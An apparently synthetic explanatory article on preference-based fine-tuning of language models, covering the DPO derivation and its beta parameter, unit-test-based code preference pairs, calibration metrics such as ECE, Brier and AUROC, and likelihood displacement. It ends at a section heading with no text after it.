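# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models for code correctness and calibrated uncertainty

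## Preference pairs, correct code and calibrated confidence

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers take two answers to the same prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable relative to the other. The two answers form a preference pair, with the better one called the chosen answer and the other the rejected answer. In the method's early years, people made most of these judgements, and they judged helpfulness, tone and safety. Researchers have since applied the method to two goals with a more factual standard: programs that work, and confidence that matches how often the model is right. These goals can conflict, because training a model to prefer right answers may also make it more confident in its wrong ones.

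### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model treated as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token has probability 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has probability 0.36 and a program of 200 tokens about 0.00004. A tiny probability is therefore normal for a long program, and is almost no evidence of whether the program works.

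A model that has only been pretrained on web text just continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals (an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; Lambert, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers, minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that it usually excludes the prompt tokens.

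Imitation has an important weakness for code, which is that the training signal doesn't single out the tokens that make a program work. If a correct program contains `<=` where a broken one contains `<`, fine-tuning on the correct program raises the probability of perhaps two hundred tokens without singling out the `<=`. A comparison supplies the missing negative example. According to Lambert, SFT makes a per-token update towards one specific response, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good demonstrations are expensive and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

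The older way of learning from comparisons uses a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Paid labellers then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score $r$. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Finally, the team applied reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the language model in small steps towards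 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting point. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers now usually combine preference pairs with other training methods. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, used about a million preference pairs after SFT, followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores new samples from the model. Developers have since put far more computing into this kind of reinforcement learning.

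### Correct code

Code can be checked automatically with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a given input and check the output. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging code-writing models by such tests, counting a program as correct if it passes the tests for its problem. Most earlier evaluations had compared the program's text with a reference solution, which penalises programs that do the same job in a different way. Chen and colleagues found that broken programs often resembled the reference more closely than working ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, contains 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

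One of those problems is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. A program that adds up every number in an even position, odd or not, still passes the first two examples in the problem statement. It correctly returns 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 and 9 for a list of five threes. It fails only the third example, the list 30, 13, 24, 321, where it returns 54 instead of 0.

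The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single generated program. Because the output varies from sample to sample, researchers often draw $n$ programs per problem, count the $c$ that pass, and average $c/n$ over all problems. (For the chance that at least one of $k$ programs passes, Chen and colleagues estimate $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which reduces to $c/n$ when $k$ is 1.) Their model, Codex, since surpassed, passed the tests for the odd-numbers problem 17% of the time. Its pass@1 on the benchmark was 28.8%, but with 100 attempts per problem it solved 70.2%. This variation is useful for preference training because a model that sometimes solves a problem will, with enough samples, write both a working and a broken program for the same prompt.

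Passing tests is evidence that a program is correct, but not proof. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a model-written program that had to maintain two lists, A and B, and sometimes copy one onto the other. The program copied with `A = B`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to A also changes B. It passed all 16 tests that an automatic procedure had selected, but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests, which, unlike the 16, copied a list, updated one of the two, and then queried the other.

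How often incorrect programs pass depends on the tests and on what is counted. In a sample of problems that *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) examined, an average of 8.27% of incorrect programs passed every original test, and extra generated tests cut the figure to 2.11%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) instead measured how many passing programs were wrong. Of 216 model-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, the full hidden tests of the programming site LeetCode rejected 4, or 1.85%. This second kind of figure measures how far a passing program can be trusted, and it depends on how often the model writes correct programs. If 8.27% of incorrect programs and all correct ones pass, about 2% of passing programs are wrong when the model writes correct programs 80% of the time, and 43% are wrong when it does so 10% of the time.

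Tests that cover too few cases also make models look more accurate than they are. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to HumanEval, measured pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. Tests can fail correct code too. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) asked models to fill in missing lines from real projects. In one comparison, 6.89% of the completions that exactly matched the original line still failed a test, because the result depended on network conditions or execution order.

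### Calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. The idea comes from fields such as weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and it differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

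A language model's confidence can be measured in more than one way. Token confidence is based on the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it writes, usually averaged so that long answers don't score low just because of their length. Stated confidence is what the model writes in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". The two can differ, and token confidence may reflect how predictable a text is more than whether it is true. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of line completions, and those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests only 52% of the time.

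Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held a set of answers fixed and changed only that text. The average token confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which also included a request for the model's confidence. People who use a chatbot normally see neither number and have to rely on its stated confidence or its tone.

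Several measures of calibration are in use, and a small example separates them. A model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the calibration gap is 0.30, on the side of overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) generalises this gap. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

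$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

All ten answers share a bin here, so ECE is 0.30 as well. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$.

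AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. With ten identical confidences, every comparison is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The table compares this model with two others that give the same ten answers.

| Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Gap | ECE (ten bins) | Brier | AUROC |
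|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

The model in the middle row ranks its answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.90 would reject every mistake. It is still badly calibrated, since it gives 87% confidence to four answers that are all wrong. AUROC cannot detect this because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, it stays the same when a model raises all its confidences by the same amount. The model in the bottom row has the opposite defect. It gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which yields an ECE of zero but no information about any particular answer. The Brier score does better here, because it rewards both separating right answers from wrong ones and getting the level of confidence right. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the middle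 row, ten equal bins separate 0.92 from 0.87 and give an ECE of 0.40, while five equal bins put them together and give 0.30.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 69% correctly, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.096 and 0.198 respectively. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, so the absolute ECE values may not carry over to ordinary use. Calibration can also vary with language and with how confidence is measured. On a multiple-choice benchmark in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, whereas in English the two were about equal. Sanz-Guerrero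 and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' reports for nine recent model families.

### Two kinds of pair

For code, the prompt is a programming problem, the chosen answer is a program that passes the tests, and the rejected answer is one that fails. In the odd-numbers problem, the program that checks both conditions would be chosen and the one that forgets "odd" would be rejected. A computer can assign thousands of these labels, and they are more informative than most preference labels. Lambert stresses that "chosen" ordinarily means only better than the alternative, and that both answers may be wrong. Here the chosen program has at least met a fixed standard, though that standard is only as good as the tests.

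In a preference pair for calibrated confidence, the chosen answer expresses confidence that matches its chance of being right, and the rejected answer is overconfident. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from a human feedback dataset that nearly fits this pattern. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, "as of my last update", and advised checking a current source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. But Zuma had left office in 2018, so the rejected answer was wrong as well as blunt. A model trained on this pair could learn to be accurate, to hedge, or just to write more.

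A cleaner pair would keep the answer fixed and vary only the confidence. If a model gets a question right in six samples out of ten, the chosen version might say "about 60% sure" and the rejected version "95% sure". The label has to come from the model's record over many samples or many similar questions, because checking that one answer against the truth would not show which version to choose.

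## How direct preference optimisation works

DPO replaces the last two stages of the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model and the reinforcement learning, with a single loss that developers minimise by ordinary gradient descent. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the same objective that PPO maximises, using little more than logarithms.

### The Bradley–Terry model

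InstructGPT's reward model turned two scores into a chance of being preferred. The formula it used is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

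The odds are therefore $e^{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}$ to 1, so a lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, and collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish them.

The preference model suits judges who sometimes disagree, and who disagree more when two answers are close. Unit tests don't produce this kind of disagreement. If a working program beats a broken one every time, the probability that it wins is exactly 1, which no finite difference in score can produce. DPO still runs on such labels, but the difference being fitted has no upper limit.

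### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that the scores are known. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that writes high-scoring answers while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. For each prompt, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

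The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy writes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. Beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

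PPO works towards this objective by trial and error, but the best policy also has an exact formula. Putting both terms under one average gives

$$-\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers. It only fails to add up to 1, which dividing by its total puts right:

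$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is at most zero, reaching it only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

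For example, suppose the reference model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one. The best policy solves the problem 40% of the time at a beta of 1, 65% of the time at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1. The working programs keep the same proportions relative to each other, because their probabilities are all multiplied by the same factor. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a program with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however good it is.

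Computing this formula directly is infeasible for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ possible texts of 200 tokens.

### Cancelling the constant

DPO gets round the sum by reading the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, it asks for which reward a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

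$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair have the same prompt, so the term cancels. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"), and let $\rho^*(y)$ be the ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Then

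$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho^*(y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(y_l)\big)$$

Every quantity in the two ratios is the probability of a known text under a known model, which a computer can work out in one pass. The separate reward model has dropped out, and its place is taken by the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \rho_\theta(y), \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

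where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy in training. An answer has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more probable and a negative one if training has made it less probable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this costs no generality in principle: any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can express correspond to the implicit reward of some policy.

### The loss, its gradient and an example

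The last step is standard statistics. DPO looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin of the pair. The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

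Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The weight sets the strength of this push. It is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice, so it approaches 1 when they rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin and 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. (An appendix to the original paper prints the weight with its sign reversed; the main text is correct.) Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the model degenerate.

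Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, so the chosen answer is now $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as before training, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. Multiplying by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, with a margin of 0.5. The modelled preference is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. The table compares this pair with others at the same beta.

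| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| The example reversed | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Well separated | +10 | −20 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Badly ordered | −20 | +10 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

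In the example, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of 148, while the modelled preference has only risen from 50% to 62%. The factor is large because these are probabilities of whole answers, so small changes to each token multiply. If the chosen answer is a 200-token program, a log-ratio of +2 is equivalent to making each token about 1% more probable.

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 give the same gap as +2 and −3, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable.

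Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, because the weight depends on how much the answers' relative probability has changed since training began, not on which answer is now more probable. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one. After training has moved the pair to the log-ratios in the example, the rejected answer is still nearly seven times as probable, even though the loss has fallen to 0.47. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that even the best policy $\pi^*$ favours the rejected answer whenever the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of that answer is larger than the true reward gap divided by beta.

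Their conclusion that DPO and reinforcement learning then optimise different objectives seems too strong. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, $\pi^*$ also minimises the DPO loss, whichever answer the reference model makes more likely. Their analysis does show that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model will write the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. For example, a model that almost never writes working programs for some problem may still write mostly broken ones after fitting its preference pairs.

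### What a training run needs

A DPO run needs a set of preference pairs, a frozen reference model and a value for beta. The reference model is usually the model produced by SFT, and the policy starts as a copy of it. When the answers in the dataset came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference, so that the answers are closer to what the reference model might have written.

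Each training step takes a batch of pairs and computes the log-probability of both answers in each pair under the policy and the reference model. A few lines of code then calculate the loss from these values. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities can be computed once before training starts. The policy doesn't generate answers during training, whereas PPO needs new answers throughout and usually another network that learns to predict their scores. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarising forum posts, and they report that they hardly tuned these settings.

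### Beta

In the objective, beta sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it scales the log-ratios used to compute the modelled preference. In both roles, a smaller beta allows the policy to move further from the reference model. Suppose judges prefer one answer to another 70% of the time. The loss is lowest when the modelled preference is also 0.70, which requires a margin of 0.85. At a beta of 0.5, the policy reaches that margin by changing the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 5. At a beta of 0.1, it needs a factor of about 4,800. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the rejected answer, whose probability has to fall further to fit a given preference rate when beta is small.

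That is how the minimum of the loss behaves, but training may stop well before the minimum. Beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it makes every update weaker. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of beta with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At the lowest values the model hardly left the reference. The KL divergence was highest at a beta of about 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, and was down to 0.54 at 0.01. Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that learning on a pair effectively ends once its gradient falls below some threshold $\tau$. The log-ratio gap then stops growing at

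$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

which peaks when beta is about 4.6 times the threshold. If beta is less than twice the threshold, the pair never starts to move.

The usual setting of 0.1 is far above the peak in these experiments, on the side where the standard interpretation of beta holds. The adaptive optimisers that most developers use, such as AdamW, also hide much of the effect, although Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW at very small betas. A more common consequence is that losses from runs with different betas can't be compared. A log-ratio gap of 5 at a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 50 at a beta of 0.01 both give a loss of 0.47, even though the second policy has moved ten times as far on the log scale.

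### One dataset or repeated rounds

In its original form, DPO is an offline method, so all the preference pairs are collected before training begins. The loss depends only on the answers in those pairs. Kim and colleagues show that a policy could halve the probability of every answer in the dataset, move the freed probability to unlabelled answers, and still have the same loss. Real networks don't redistribute probability so freely, because they use the same weights for similar texts. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of another answer that resembled the chosen one also rose. DPO generalises through this effect, but the loss doesn't measure whether it generalises correctly.

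Shared weights cause a second difficulty. The derivation assumed a policy that can represent any distribution over answers, but a real model usually can't fit all its pairs exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest available fit to the preference probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data. They construct a toy model with three answers and a single adjustable weight, which can make the second-best answer more likely only by making the best less likely. If most of the data compares the second-best answer with the worst, DPO makes the second-best more likely, and the policy's average reward ends up lower than before training. This happens because of which pairs the dataset contains, even though nothing is wrong with the labels.

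Repeated rounds address both problems by comparing answers from the current model. In each round, the current policy writes several answers per prompt, a judge labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy then writes the answers for the next round. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) calls pairs on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it, and notes that having a person or a reward model judge them throughout training is demanding. A less demanding compromise is to sample one batch from the starting model just before training. For code, the judge can be a test suite, so the main extra work is generating and running the programs.

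Many versions also replace the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the penalty set by beta still limits how far the policy moves in each round but no longer limits its total distance from the original model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so if every round reached its exact solution, two rounds at a beta of 1 would produce the same policy as one round at 0.5. The success rate on the problem that the reference model solved 20% of the time would rise to 40% after the first round, 65% after the second and 83% after the third.

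Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the choice between offline and online training as a matter of degree, set by how many updates pass before the model that writes the answers is refreshed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with automatically checked answers, a setting close to code with unit tests. The original model scored 47.4% on the Math500 benchmark, and DPO on one fixed set of its answers raised this to 53.7%. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9%, every 10 updates 57.2%, and every update 58.7%. The standard errors are a little over one point, so the three refreshed versions are about equal, and refreshing every 100 updates was enough to get the full improvement. The reference model also needed refreshing, because when it stayed frozen, the trained model's answers were more likely to become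 extremely short, and its accuracy fell as they did.

Fresh samples may not be the only reason that repeated rounds help. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gave both methods the same initial pairs. For the repeated rounds, they trained a separate preference model on those pairs and used it to label the new answers, without adding any human judgements. Three rounds still beat one pass over the fixed data, with models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the preference model, which was more accurate on new answers than DPO's implicit reward. Unit tests have a further advantage, because running a new program gives information that wasn't in the original data.

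### What the model has learned

DPO fits the odds that one answer would be preferred to another. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ again standing for the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, those odds are

$$\frac{P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)} = \left(\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)^{\beta}$$

For the worked example, the odds are $148^{0.1}$, or about 1.65 to 1, which is equivalent to the earlier 62%. This is the probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one, not the probability that it is correct. A pair of right answers, one tidier than the other, can have the same odds as a pair of wrong answers, one less badly wrong. The implicit reward of a single answer is no better as an estimate of correctness. Adding a constant to every true reward for a prompt would leave all the preferences unchanged, so the data can't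 show whether the answers to that prompt are mostly good or mostly bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly concludes that ordinary reward models need a further calibration step to convert their scores into probabilities of correctness.

Preference pairs built from unit tests don't record how often the model solves a problem. Suppose the model solves one problem in 1 attempt out of 100 and another in 99. With enough samples, each problem yields a pair in which the chosen program passes and the rejected one fails, and the loss receives the same label for both. A calibrated model would have to express the difference between those success rates.

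Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that training on truthful comparisons can make accurate probabilities inaccurate. They trained a small language model to predict the result of a simulated robot's push, as probabilities over 12 possible outcomes, until its estimates of the risk of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued training with a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of outcomes, always marking the one closer to what had happened as preferred. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation at hand. The loss raises the preferred outcome's probability relative to the other's, and an outcome that never happens can still be preferred if the alternative is further from the truth. Their loss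 matches DPO with a beta of 1 and a reference model that gives all outcomes equal probability. They did not test a real reference model or other values of beta, so the size of the shift may not carry over to ordinary DPO.

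## Why the probability of the preferred answer can fall, and the variants that respond

During DPO training, the chosen answers often become less probable. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and the rejected answer a probability of 4% each, and beta is 0.1. If training moves the log-ratios to +3 and −2, the chosen answer's probability rises to 80% and the rejected answer's falls to 0.5%. If it moves them to −2 and −7, the chosen answer's probability falls to 0.5% and the rejected answer's to 0.004%. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the loss is the same, 0.47. But in the second case, the total probability of all other answers rises from 92% to more than 99%.

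*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the preference loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, to rule out explanations that depend on long answers or large datasets. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the chosen answer, then ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

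| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Notable gains by answers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

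When the pair was Yes and No, the lost probability went mainly to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When the two answers were close in meaning, it often went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The preferred answer can lose probability because of how a model scores its next token. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each token in the vocabulary has a similar list. A token's score is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden state towards the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's. Suppose each token's list has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with Yes at (1, 0), No at (−1, 0) and Never at (−1.2, 1). The step for preferring No to Never points in the direction of No minus Never, which is (0.2, −1). It changes the score of Never by −1.24, of No by −0.2 and of Yes by +0.2.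 No's score rises relative to Never's, as intended, but falls relative to Yes's, because Never is the stronger disagreement and moving away from it also moves the model towards agreement.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect with full-length answers when they tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model rated refusals above compliance, with a reward model breaking ties. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

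Displacement is often harmless, though. As Razin and colleagues note, developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following.

### Why similar answers are at risk

Kim and colleagues attribute displacement partly to each update's effect on similar answers. In their experiments, one DPO step on a single pair raised the chosen answer's probability, while one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen answers.

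The two answers in a pair can affect each other in the same way. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, and $s$ for the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. A small training step of size $\eta$ on this pair then changes the log-probabilities by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx \eta\beta s\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

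The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change to the weights would make both answers more probable. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen answer becomes less probable, which can happen only if the rejected answer has the larger gradient. For example, if the gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 1.6, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected answer's by 2.4. The gap still widens by 1.8, so the loss decreases. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that the similarity of the gradients determines the direction of the change. In its experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell, while the rejected answers' fell throughout.

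Razin and colleagues use a score of the same form to predict which pairs cause displacement. They add up the model's hidden states over each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, which they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sorted a general preference dataset by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

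When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO no longer reduced the refusal rate.

### Pairs of programs

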